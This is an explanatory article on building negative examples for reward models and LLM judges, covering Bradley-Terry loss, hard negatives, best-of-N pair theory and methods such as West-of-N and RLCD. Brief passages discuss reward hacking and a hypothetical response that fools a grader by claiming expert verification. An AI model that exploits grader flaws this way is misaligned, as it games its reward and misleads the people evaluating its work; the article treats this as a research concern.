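# Constructing negative examples for training learned graders and reward models

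## What is a negative example, and how does a grader learn from it?

A learned grader is a model that scores, ranks, or passes or fails the responses of other models. It learns its standard from examples, whereas an ordinary computer check follows a written rule. Developers of large language models (LLMs) use learned graders because training and testing produce far more responses than people can grade. Some of the examples are good responses, and the rest are negative examples, which the grader is trained to score low or fail.

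Suppose the prompt is "A train leaves at 14:10 and travels for 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" The right answer is 15:45. A negative example could be a response that works through the sum but ends at 15:35, or a remark about the view from the carriage window. The wrong sum is a near-miss negative (many papers say "hard negative"), which resembles a good response but has a decisive fault. The remark is a weak negative, which is clearly worse than the right answer. A grader can learn to reject the remark without doing any arithmetic, so the choice of negatives affects what the grader ends up measuring.

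### Kinds of grader and their uses

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes a reward model as a language model that gives a response a single score for how well it fits human preferences. An LLM judge gives its verdict in text. The judges in the same paper return only a yes or a no, but a judge can also explain its verdict, which *CompassJudger-2* (2025) presents as the main advantage over a bare reward value. A verifier decides whether an answer is correct, usually by comparing it with a reference answer, so a good one would accept "a quarter to four in the afternoon" for the train. A safety classifier flags harmful text, so its labels are reversed, and its negative examples are harmless texts that it must leave unflagged.

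These kinds overlap, since a verifier may well be an LLM judge with a reference answer in its prompt. The distinction between all of them and hand-written rules is clearer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, separate model-based rewards from rule-based ones such as correctness checks and format constraints. A rule that searches a response for the string "15:45" needs no negative examples, but it rejects the equally correct "a quarter to four". Pan and colleagues also distinguish graders that score a whole response from graders that score each reasoning step. For a step-level grader, the negative is a single faulty step, such as the claim that 95 minutes is an hour and 25 minutes.

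Graders have three uses. The first is ranking, where a developer samples several responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) tested reward models with 16 candidates per prompt, and other groups use hundreds. The second use is supplying the reward when a developer trains a policy, the model whose responses the grader scores. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training raises the policy's expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started from. The third use is evaluation, where the grader's verdicts become the reported result. *CompassVerifier* (2025) describes a verifier built for both training and evaluation.

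A false acceptance, where the grader passes a response that should fail, does more harm in training than in ranking, because it spoils only one choice in ranking but training rewards the fault each time the policy repeats it. This can lead to reward hacking, where the grade rises but the work doesn't improve. Pan and colleagues add that a policy in training moves steadily further from the responses in the grader's training data, so the grader has to extrapolate. If the same grader also marks the final evaluation, nobody will notice the problem. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls this a circular test even when the training and evaluation graders are different models from the same family, and recommends an unrelated judge, a held-out set of human ratings or a checkable proxy.

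### Learning from pairs

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with a chosen response and a rejected one, and the rejected response is the negative example. The usual training objective goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to response y on prompt x. The margin m is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one:

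m = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

The Bradley-Terry model turns this margin into a probability that the chosen response is the better one, by means of the sigmoid function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(m)

The loss is large when the reward model ranks the pair incorrectly and close to zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

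Each pair's contribution to that adjustment depends on the slope of the loss. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is σ(m) − 1, which equals −σ(−m). This derivative is negative, so training increases the margin. Its magnitude, σ(−m), is the pair's gradient weight.

| Margin m | Probability σ(m) | Loss −log σ(m) | Gradient weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
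| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

A pair at margin 0 therefore carries about 28 times the weight of a pair at margin 4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this drop in weight "a form of implicit hard-example mining", because training automatically concentrates on the pairs that the reward model has not yet separated. For the train question, the remark about the view may reach a margin of 4 early on, and further remarks like it then teach the grader almost nothing. The response ending at 15:35 may still have a margin near zero and keep half its weight. Weak negatives teach the grader something at the start, when every margin is small.

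The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. A reward model that gives the 15:45 response −3 and the 15:35 response −5 has the same loss as one that gives them 12 and 10. The scores can rank two responses to one prompt, but training doesn't set the score at which a response becomes acceptable, so a pass mark has to come from elsewhere.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Distance Distracts* that the full update is the gradient weight multiplied by a second factor, how sensitive the margin is to the model's parameters. A typical reward model is a language model with a linear scoring layer on top, and the language model turns each response into a list of numbers, its representation. At the scoring layer, the second factor is exactly the distance between the two responses' representations. For the layers below, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound that grows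 with this distance. Two nearly identical responses have nearly identical representations, so their contributions to the update largely cancel, even if the model ranks them in the wrong order.

The measurements agree with the derivation. Among pairs with almost the same margin, Xie and colleagues found that gradients grew steadily with representation distance. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs for testing reward models, the two responses in reasoning pairs had the closest representations and produced the smallest gradients. Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by its representation distance, taken relative to a running average. With 80,000 training pairs from a mixed collection, NormBT raised accuracy on the reasoning pairs from 75.4% to 80.7% for a reward model built on Gemma 2B, and from 71.7% to 76.9% for one built on Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy on the Chat-Hard category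 did not improve for either model. These results qualify the lesson of the table, because a near-miss negative can have a high gradient weight and still change the grader only a little.

### Learning from single responses

Verifiers and safety classifiers often learn from single responses, each labeled "yes" or "no". The classifier produces a score s, and σ(s) is its estimated probability that the label is "yes". The loss is −log σ(s) for a "yes" example and −log(1 − σ(s)) for a "no" example. The gradient weight of a "no" example is σ(s), which is 0.50 at a score of 0 and 0.018 at a score of −4, so here too the examples that the classifier already handles contribute little. The score has a different meaning, however. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) contrasts absolute labels such as "correct" and "incorrect" with preference data, which show only that one answer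 is better than another. A classifier's score has a natural zero point, where both labels are equally likely, and developers can set a pass mark above or below it. An LLM judge can learn in much the same way if training raises the probability of the word "incorrect" after the response that ends at 15:35.

### Training the policy on pairs or groups

Many of the experiments on negative examples involve no separate grader. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy itself on preference pairs. DPO puts an implicit reward in the place of the reward model's score:

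implicit reward = β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, usually the policy before this training, and β is a constant that sets the scale of the implicit reward. The loss is again −log σ(margin), where the margin is now the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the gradient weight shrinks in the same way. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it can fall while both responses become less probable. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, link this effect, known as likelihood displacement, to pairs whose two responses are very similar.

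A reward model thus learns to give a rejected response a low score, while a DPO policy learns to write it less often. A finding about DPO policies may carry over to graders because the losses have the same form, but someone has to train a grader to test whether it does. Some graders are also policies, since an LLM judge is a language model that writes text. *CompassJudger-2* mentions two judges trained with DPO, Con-J and RISE.

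Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning and does need grades. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of responses, a grader or a rule scores them, and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose three of four responses to the train question end at 15:45 and one ends at 15:35. With grades of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75, and the wrong response is 0.75 below it. If the grader also gives the wrong response a 1, all four grades equal the average and the policy learns nothing from the group. The low-graded responses are negative examples for the policy, but in basic GRPO they don't change the grader.

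### Three meanings of "difficult"

Researchers agree that the difficulty of a negative example matters, but they do not all measure the same thing.

Some researchers call a pair difficult when its two responses are close in quality. Pang and colleagues measure difficulty by the difference between the two responses' ratings, with a smaller difference counting as more difficult. In UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 61,000 pairs with ratings from LLMs, roughly half the pairs differ by less than one point. Two correct answers to the train question, one of them slightly better laid out, would form such a pair. People can often disagree about which response is better, and the label may be wrong. Oprea and Bâra tested ten language models as graders on human preference data from Anthropic, where many pairs differ only subtly. Without extra features, none reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74, on a scale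 where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Other papers call a negative "hard" when its text closely resembles the text it is paired with. The instructions in *Anyprefer* (2025), a system for producing preference data, list "The capital of France is London" as a good negative for "The capital of France is Paris", and "France is a country in Europe" as a bad one because it strays too far from the topic. *VaPR* (2025), which concerns models that read both images and text, makes hard negatives by editing the chosen response while keeping its style and length nearly the same. Resemblance is easy to measure, for example by word overlap. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026), a study of models that represent opinions as vectors (and so not of graders), the hard negatives had a word overlap of 0.70 with the text they imitated, compared with 0.12 for the easy ones.

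The third meaning is a small margin under the current grader. The Bradley-Terry loss uses this margin, which depends on both the pair and the grader and so changes during training. In practice, researchers often compute it with another model in place of the grader. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) used the implicit rewards of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained with DPO to select the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. It then trained different models on those pairs, which were known to be difficult only for the model that selected them.

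The response ending at 15:35 shows that a negative example's difficulty depends on whether we measure it by resemblance, quality or margin. By resemblance it is difficult, because it shares almost every word with the right answer. By quality it is easy, because the wrong time would make somebody miss a connection. Its margin is near zero if the grader cannot add times, and perhaps 4 or more if it can. Xie and colleagues give a real example of the same kind, two almost identical pieces of code, one of which contains a logical error that makes it useless.

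The measures also disagree across whole datasets. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found only a weak correlation on UltraFeedback between an external reward model's margins and the implicit margins of small DPO policies, although the implicit margins of two policies of different sizes agreed closely. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a pair in which the reward model preferred the wrong answer by 6.2, while the policy's implicit margin was −5.5, meaning that the policy favoured the right one. A mislabelled pair like this looks like a very difficult example. Its gradient weight is 0.996, so training on it pushes the policy towards the wrong answer almost as strongly as any pair can.

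This confusion explains some of the contradictory advice in the literature. Pang and colleagues trained policies with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs at each of three levels of rating gap, and the policies did worse as the gap shrank. Qi and colleagues recommend small margins, and on the same dataset their selected 10% of pairs beat a random 10% both for reward models (73.3% against 70.2% on RewardBench) and for DPO policies. Training on the full dataset still gave a better reward model (73.9%), as it did on three of their four datasets. The two papers' results are compatible within what each tested, since Pang and colleagues rank pairs by ratings and Qi and colleagues rank them by implicit reward.

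But some of the disagreement is substantive. Deng and colleagues also kept 10% of UltraFeedback, and they report gains of 3 to 8 percentage points over the full set for their DPO policies. They discarded pairs with a low margin from either source, including the implicit reward, while Qi and colleagues keep those pairs. Qi and colleagues even rank pairs with negative margins first, where the selector disagrees with the label, whereas Deng and colleagues exclude them as probable errors. The selectors also differ. One group used small models trained briefly on a sample of the data, and the other used a fully trained 8-billion-parameter model, so it is hard to say how much of the conflict comes from the pairs and how much from the selectors.

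## How does the choice of negatives determine what the grader measures?

A reward model trained on preference pairs learns how much more often a response appears on the chosen side than on the rejected side, because the pairs contain no other measure of quality. Changing the negatives can therefore change the scores, even if every chosen response stays the same.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out when this is exactly true. Suppose that a developer has one source of chosen responses and another of rejected ones, and for each prompt draws from the two independently. Write p₊(y|x) for the probability that the chosen source produces response y to prompt x, and p₋(y|x) for the same probability under the rejected source. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest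 when

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)] + c(x)

The constant c(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, and the data do not fix it, since only score gaps enter the loss.

For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, the pair with y chosen and y′ rejected occurs with probability p₊(y)·p₋(y′), and the reverse pair with probability p₊(y′)·p₋(y). The ratio of these probabilities is the odds that y is the chosen response when the two are paired. In the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of these odds is the score gap r(y) − r(y′), so the scores r(y) = log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)) reproduce the odds exactly. *RLVF* (2024), a paper on learning from verbal feedback, contains the same formula for pairs in which one policy writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the dispreferred ones.

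The result is different when a person decides which of two responses is better. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) assumes the Luce choice rule, under which a person picks each option with a probability proportional to a fixed weight. The best reward is then the logarithm of the person's preference distribution, plus a constant. The source of the responses cancels out because it affects both orders of a pair equally. So the choice of negatives sets the grader's target when a response's source decides its label, but only determines which comparisons the grader trains on when a person labels every pair.

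### Four answers to the train question

Many developers let the source decide. They sample N candidates from a base distribution, usually a language model's responses to the prompt, and put the best one on the chosen side. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, applied the log-ratio result to this method. They assume that whoever picks the best candidate follows a hidden true reward without ties. Let F(y) be the share of the base distribution that is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the share that is strictly worse. Then

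P(y is the best of N) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

None of the N candidates can be better than y, and the subtraction removes the cases in which all of them are strictly worse. The corresponding formula for the worst of N is (1 − F⁻(y))^N − (1 − F(y))^N.

Suppose a model gives four responses to the train question, each with probability 0.25. From best to worst, they are the right time (A), 15:35 after plausible working (B), "some time in the evening" (C) and the remark about the view (D). The chosen response is the best of four. The developer draws the negatives independently, either at random from the base distribution or as the worst of another four. With the constant set to zero, the formulas give these scores:

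| Response | Probability as best of 4 | Probability as random negative | Score against random | Probability as worst of 4 | Score against worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.684 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 0.004 | 5.16 |
| B | 0.254 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.059 | 1.47 |
| C | 0.059 | 0.25 | −1.45 | 0.254 | −1.47 |
| D | 0.004 | 0.25 | −4.16 | 0.684 | −5.16 |

Both graders rank the four responses correctly, and the best-of-N paper proves that this holds for any N and any base distribution. But the gap between A's and B's scores grows from 0.99 with random negatives to 3.70 with worst-of-four negatives. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these gaps correspond to a 73% and a 98% chance that A is preferred to B. With random negatives, B appears about as often among the positives as among the negatives, so it scores close to zero although it is wrong. Worst-of-four negatives almost never include A and seldom include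 B, which widens the gap between their scores.

Training with random negatives also spaces the grader's scores unevenly. The gap is widest, at 2.71, between the two useless responses (C and D) and narrowest, at 0.99, between the right answer (A) and the near miss (B).

The scores depend only on the order of the responses and on how often the base distribution produces each one. B would score 0.02 whether its error delayed the traveller by ten minutes or ten hours, as long as it stayed in second place. A wide margin is therefore not evidence of a serious fault. This hardly matters for best-of-n selection, since the two graders would pick the same response, but it matters in reinforcement learning because a gap of 3.70 can move the policy further from the starting model than a gap of 0.99.

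### Why real pairs only approach the formula

Developers usually take the negative from the same N candidates as the chosen response instead of drawing it independently. Best-versus-random pairs use a random one of the remaining N − 1 candidates, and best-versus-worst pairs use the lowest-ranked one.

The log ratio depends on pairs in which B is chosen over A, and drawing both responses from the same group removes them. With independent random negatives, B is the chosen response in 27% of the pairs that contain A and B, because A can be drawn as a negative after B has won its own group of four. Those pairs keep the score gap at 0.99. When both responses come from the same group, A always wins, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens and no finite gap minimizes it. The trained grader's gap is finite only because of the limits of the model and its training. Real pairs of this kind therefore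 show which response is better without showing how much better it is.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for a reward model with bounded scores, the best grader for real pairs and the best grader for independently drawn pairs become more alike as the number of candidates, N, grows. They measure the gap as the average squared difference between the two graders' margins. For best-versus-random pairs, the gap is at most a constant divided by N − 1, because removing the winner from a large set of candidates hardly changes what is left, so a random loser is nearly an independent draw. For best-versus-worst pairs, the bound falls exponentially, because with many candidates both methods almost always pair the very best response with the very worst.

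These theorems are weaker in practice than they look. They assume that averaging any two permitted reward models gives another permitted one, which is true of a linear scoring layer on a frozen language model but not in general of a network trained end to end. Their constants are unknown and become very large as the permitted range of scores widens. At N = 4, the scores in the table are better used to predict which way the negatives will shift a real grader's scores than to predict the scores themselves.

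Independence fails more severely when a developer makes one response by editing the other. The response ending at 15:35, for example, could be a copy of the right answer with one digit changed, which would make the negative entirely dependent on the right answer. Pukdee and colleagues warn in their earlier paper that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit such data, though training still finds the closest fit possible with a single score per response. To measure the resulting error, they built synthetic preferences containing cycles, in which a tends to beat b, b tends to beat c and c tends to beat a, so that no set of scores could match them. With 131,072 training pairs, the reward model came as close to its target scores as one trained on data without cycles, but its predicted preference probabilities were off by 0.066 on average, compared with 0.028 for the other model. They did not run this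 test on edited responses, so the size of the problem for near-miss negatives made by editing is unknown.

### Wider margins, fewer middling comparisons

With unlimited data, a grader would learn the log ratio. With a few thousand pairs, how close it gets depends partly on the margin between the two responses' target scores. A grader still ranks a pair correctly if its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin, so it can make larger errors on pairs with wide margins without misranking them.

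The other is connectivity, which measures how well the training pairs cover the comparisons in the test. For any two reward functions the model could represent, the average squared difference between their margins on the training pairs is divided by the same average on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. If it is close to zero, two graders can agree on nearly every training pair and still disagree on the test, and the training data cannot show which one is right.

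Pukdee and colleagues combine the two in a lower bound on the grader's accuracy, meaning the share of test pairs that it ranks correctly. For any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a target margin of at least k) − C / (k² · connectivity)

where C shrinks as the number of training pairs grows.

A larger N improves one property at the expense of the other. Against independent random negatives, the margin between y and y′ is N · log[F(y)/F(y′)] plus a term that stays bounded, so it grows roughly in proportion to N. Meanwhile the chosen responses crowd together at the top, and comparisons between middling responses become rare. For the train question, this can be worked out exactly:

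| N | Gap between A and B, independent random negatives | Share of best-versus-random pairs that compare B with C | Share of best-versus-worst pairs that compare B with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 12.2% | 5.6% |
| 16 | 4.59 | 0.45% | 0.0015% |

At N = 16, about one best-versus-worst pair in 65,000 compares the near miss with the vague answer. Best-versus-random pairs still often contain B or C, but almost always as the loser to A, so they don't show which of the two is better. The grader can learn that only from the few direct comparisons or from features that B and C share with other responses.

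The best-of-N paper proves that margins grow, but its proof that connectivity falls is incomplete. For random negatives, the lower bound on connectivity shrinks exponentially with N, but the upper bound contains a term that does not shrink. For worst-of-N negatives, the upper bound never drops below a fixed constant. The theorems therefore allow connectivity to fall steeply but do not guarantee that it will. Better evidence comes from measurements by Pukdee and colleagues, in which connectivity decreased as N grew on both synthetic data and UltraFeedback.

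The difficulty of the negatives also affects connectivity. In the earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues trained small reward models on a synthetic task with 16 items and known true scores. They shifted the negatives from very low-scoring items to very high-scoring ones, adjusting the chosen items each time to keep the target scores the same. Connectivity was highest, at 3.97, when the negatives were slightly easier than a uniform draw, compared with 3.28 for the uniform draw itself. It fell to 0.03 for the easiest negatives and 0.006 for the hardest. When all the negatives score very low, or all score very high, large parts of the range go uncompared. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

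In the same paper, Pukdee and colleagues looked for this pattern in real preference data. They trained four graders, each a linear scoring layer on a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 10,000 pairs from a different dataset for each grader. They then tested all four on UltraFeedback prompts and responses.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
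| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the narrowest margins but beats the two datasets that concentrate on safety, which cover fewer of the comparisons in the test. This fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to establish it, and PKU-SafeRLHF does slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having a quarter of its connectivity. The connectivity estimates also look unreliable. Connectivity is by definition 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback's estimated connectivity to its own test set is 0.0009, lower than SHP's. The worst-case ratio is probably hard to estimate in a representation with thousands of dimensions.

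### Two rules for building pairs

Pukdee and colleagues draw two practical rules from this analysis, one of which concerns the number of candidates, N. When preference labels are scarce, they recommend a large N, because the wide margins it produces make up for having few pairs. When labels are easy to get, for instance from an LLM judge, they recommend a small N and using the saved generation to make more pairs.

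Pukdee and colleagues tested this rule only on graders and did not train a policy on the scores. On the synthetic task with independent random negatives, larger N gave better accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percent. They then generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model, as the true reward. Larger N again helped when pairs were few, and best-versus-worst pairs did better than best-versus-random ones. With many pairs the differences faded, but small N never did better than large N. They suggest that connectivity may matter less here because the test does not cover all possible comparisons evenly. The UltraFeedback results therefore support using a small N to reduce generation when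 labels are plentiful, but do not show that a large N does harm.

The advice for scarce labels depends on what counts as one label. In the UltraFeedback experiment, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but needed twice as many generated responses (32,768 against 16,384). Pukdee and colleagues say that finding the best of N takes log₂ N two-way comparisons, but a knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, spread over log₂ N rounds. That is 15 comparisons for each group of 16, or 30,720 in total, against 8,192 for N = 2. On these figures, N = 16 saves labeling effort only if a person can pick the best of 16 responses with less effort than four two-way comparisons take. That seems possible for images, which Pukdee and colleagues mention, and doubtful for long pieces of reasoning.

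The other rule, the between-mass principle, concerns where the candidates come from. The between mass of a better response y and a worse response y′ is F(y) − F(y′), the share of the base distribution that is better than y′ but no better than y. The margin between the two responses grows faster with N when this share is larger. Suppose 90% of samples are no better than a good response and 60% are no better than a near miss. The margin then grows by about 0.41 with each additional candidate, since log(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41. If 85% are no better than the near miss, it grows by only about 0.06. A developer can therefore widen a particular margin by generating more responses whose quality lies between the two.

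Pukdee and colleagues derive advice from this for three kinds of task. For safety, they recommend many mediocre responses that are flawed but not dangerous, to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones. For reasoning, they recommend a generator good enough to produce many nearly correct solutions. For general instructions, they recommend responses spread over the middle and upper range of quality.

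The researchers tested this advice by making responses from one band of reward scores more or less common before building best-versus-random pairs. They trained each grader on 512 pairs with N = 4 and averaged the results over ten runs. The clearest support came from the PKU-SafeRLHF safety data, where accuracy was highest when they added responses from the bottom 30% of scores and dropped substantially when they added responses from the top 30%. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell when they made responses from the middle or upper bands more common and rose when they made them less common, as the advice to spread responses out would suggest.

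The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are harder to interpret. Adding high-scoring responses lowered accuracy, as expected, but removing responses from the middle band raised it, although the advice for reasoning was to have more imperfect solutions. Pukdee and colleagues explain that their generator was already strong. Its responses clustered around a reward score of 25, close to the average for correct answers in the test, while incorrect answers averaged about 15. The middle of the generator's range was therefore near the average for correct answers, not midway between the two averages. This explanation is plausible, but they could tell only after looking at the scores, and a developer would have to do the same before using the rule. The GSM8K test is also unusual. Skywork-Reward-V2 often scored wrong answers above right ones, so they kept only the test pairs in which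 it scored the correct answer at least 2 points higher. The test therefore leaves out the cases where this reward model preferred the wrong answer.

### When the two sides have different authors

The rest of this paragraph is an inference from the log ratio that neither paper tests. Suppose one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, as happens when developers pair a large model with a small one. The ideal score is the log of the probability that the first model would write the response, minus the log of the probability that the second would. Statisticians use this quantity to decide which of two sources produced a text, so the ideal grader is an authorship detector. It rewards quality only to the extent that quality helps distinguish the two models.

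Suppose the stronger model answers the train question correctly 80% of the time and the weaker one 60%. Whether or not the answer is right, the stronger model also begins 50% of its responses with "Certainly", and the weaker one 5%. A correct answer adds log(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 to the score, and a wrong one adds log(0.2/0.4) = −0.69. Beginning with "Certainly" adds log(0.5/0.05) = 2.30, and not doing so adds log(0.5/0.95) = −0.64. A wrong answer that begins with "Certainly" therefore scores 1.61, and a correct answer that doesn't scores −0.35.

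More pairs from the same two models would not help, because this grader has already reached the lowest possible loss. Pukdee and colleagues point out in their earlier paper that separate "good" and "bad" generators satisfy the independence condition by design, which guarantees that the Bradley-Terry model fits. But a perfect fit doesn't help if the grader has only learned to tell which model wrote each answer. How strongly trained graders pick up such cues has to be measured. Best-of-N pairs avoid the pure form of this problem because the same model writes both answers, but a habit that happens to go with better answers will still earn a higher score.

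### Responses that neither side contains

We can also infer that a flexible reward model could give any score to a response that neither source produces without raising its training loss. The log ratio for such a response is undefined, because both sources give it zero probability. The guarantee in the earlier paper covers only pairs of responses that the data compare, and the loss includes no other pairs.

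Suppose a response to the train question gives no time but says an expert has checked the answer and found it correct. If no chosen or rejected response looks like this, the pairs don't directly train the grader to score it high or low. A real grader will still score it, and because a neural network applies the same parameters to every text, the score depends on which features the response shares with the training examples. If confident wording was more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, this response may score higher than the answer 15:45.

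By contrast, a response that appears only among the negatives has a log ratio of minus infinity, so training pushes its score down as far as the model allows. Even a few examples of a fault can therefore have a large effect, provided the same fault is absent from the chosen responses. The number of pairs is a poor measure of which faults the data covers. A million more pairs from the same two sources would make the scores more precise for the responses those sources produce, but the data still wouldn't determine a score for the claim about the expert.

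## How are negative examples made?

To make a negative example, a developer has to produce a bad response and be sure it is worse than the chosen one. Obviously bad responses are easy to label but teach a grader little. Near misses take more work to produce and verify, and some of their errors turn out not to matter.

The main procedures differ in where the bad response comes from and what evidence the developer has that it is bad. Developers also take negatives from smaller models or other prompts, train models to give wrong answers, and search for responses that fool the current grader. For safety classifiers, the negatives need to include harmless texts that resemble harmful ones.

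### Picking the worst of several samples

A developer can use an existing grader to rank the samples for the best-versus-worst pairs described in the previous section. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) first trained a base grader on half of a human preference dataset. For each prompt in the other half, the policy generated 64 responses, and the base grader compared them in a tournament to find the best and the worst. They then trained a new reward model on equal numbers of human pairs and these synthetic pairs.

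Pace and colleagues used GPT-4's judgments of Reddit summaries to estimate how many of the pairs were labeled correctly. With only two samples per prompt, the base grader has to label every pair, including those close in quality, and the resulting reward model was worse than the base grader. With more samples, the labels became more accurate than those on human pairs labeled with high confidence, and the reward model improved. Its accuracy on held-out human preferences rose by up to about 2.3%, compared with about 1% from doubling the human data in earlier work. Policies trained on the new reward models also improved. The gains were smaller where the base grader was less accurate.

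Pace and colleagues also prove that, as the number of samples grows without limit, the best-worst pair has the right label with probability at least 1 − 2ε, where ε is the base grader's largest error in predicting the probability that one response is preferable to another. If ε is 0.1, that probability is at least 80%. This guarantee is hard to use because ε is the error on the worst possible pair, which can't be determined from the base grader's test accuracy (72.5% on the summaries). The proof also assumes that, in some pair of possible responses, one is certain to be preferred.

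The method takes a lot of compute. Each pair needs 64 responses. Finding the best in a knockout tournament takes 63 comparisons, and finding the worst takes another 31 among the first-round losers. The method's characteristic flaw is that the new grader inherits the base grader's mistakes. Taking the extremes of 64 samples also favours responses that the base grader scores too high or too low. Pace and colleagues checked whether this reduced performance and found no decline up to 64 samples.

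For the train question, suppose again that a quarter of the policy's responses are remarks about the view. The worst of 64 samples will then be one of these remarks in all but about one in 100 million cases. A grader can reject it because it doesn't give a time.

### Asking for a bad answer

A method that takes less work is to ask a model for the bad response. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, gave the same language model two versions of a prompt, one that encouraged a quality and one that discouraged it. In one example, the versions differ only in the words "harmless" and "harmful". The response to the first version becomes the chosen response, and the response to the second becomes the negative example. Each pair requires generating two responses, with no grading.

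One way to make a negative example is to instruct a model to respond badly. Nobody checks the individual pairs, so the label is wrong whenever the model doesn't follow that instruction. Yang and colleagues did compare the finished graders with 2,000 human-labelled pairs. The alternative to this method was to sample two responses from one prompt and have the model choose the better one.

| Model that made the pairs | Source of the labels | Accuracy on harmlessness | Accuracy on helpfulness |
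|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Prompt | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| LLaMA 7B | Model's verdict | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | Prompt | 55.9% | 66.7% |
| LLaMA 30B | Model's verdict | 45.7% | 66.2% |

The contrasting prompts gave better graders in every case, but 52.4% is barely above guessing, and with the larger model they led by only half a point on helpfulness. Yang and colleagues also tested keeping the contrasting responses but letting the model relabel them, and used GPT-4 to compare the trained policies. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the prompt's labels in 86.0% of comparisons on harmlessness. With the 30B model the figure was 54.6%, and on story outlines GPT-4 preferred the relabelled version in 63.6%. Using the prompt's labels therefore made most sense when the available model was a poor judge, as many were in 2023.

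As the log ratio from the previous section shows, such a grader learns every difference between the responses to the two prompts, whether or not it concerns harm. If the "harmful" prompt also produces slang, the grader gives slang a lower score. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the wording of the two prompts as similar as possible. For the train question, a prompt that asks for an unhelpful reply might produce "No idea, go and look at the timetable," which a grader could reject for its dismissive tone alone.

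Pace and colleagues found that RLCD pairs improved their reward models less than best-worst pairs did. However, the RLCD pairs came from other language models, so the comparison changed both the procedure and the model that generated the pairs.

### Answering a different question

A model that tries to write badly tends to produce obviously bad text. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, avoided this by having the model write a good answer to a different instruction. The model first answers the user's instruction, which gives the chosen response. It then writes a closely related instruction with a different meaning and answers that one as well as it can. This second answer becomes the negative for the original instruction.

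For the train question, the modified instruction could be "A train arrives at 14:10 after travelling for 95 minutes. When did it leave?" The negative is then "It left at 12:35", the correct answer to the modified question. A grader can reject it without doing any arithmetic, because it gives a departure time and the user asked for an arrival time.

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of making negatives, using the same set of prompts to train Llama 3 70B as a judge. Before this training, the model scored 75.4 on RewardBench. It scored 80.7 when trained with negatives made by asking directly for a bad answer, and 83.8 when the negatives were answers to modified instructions.

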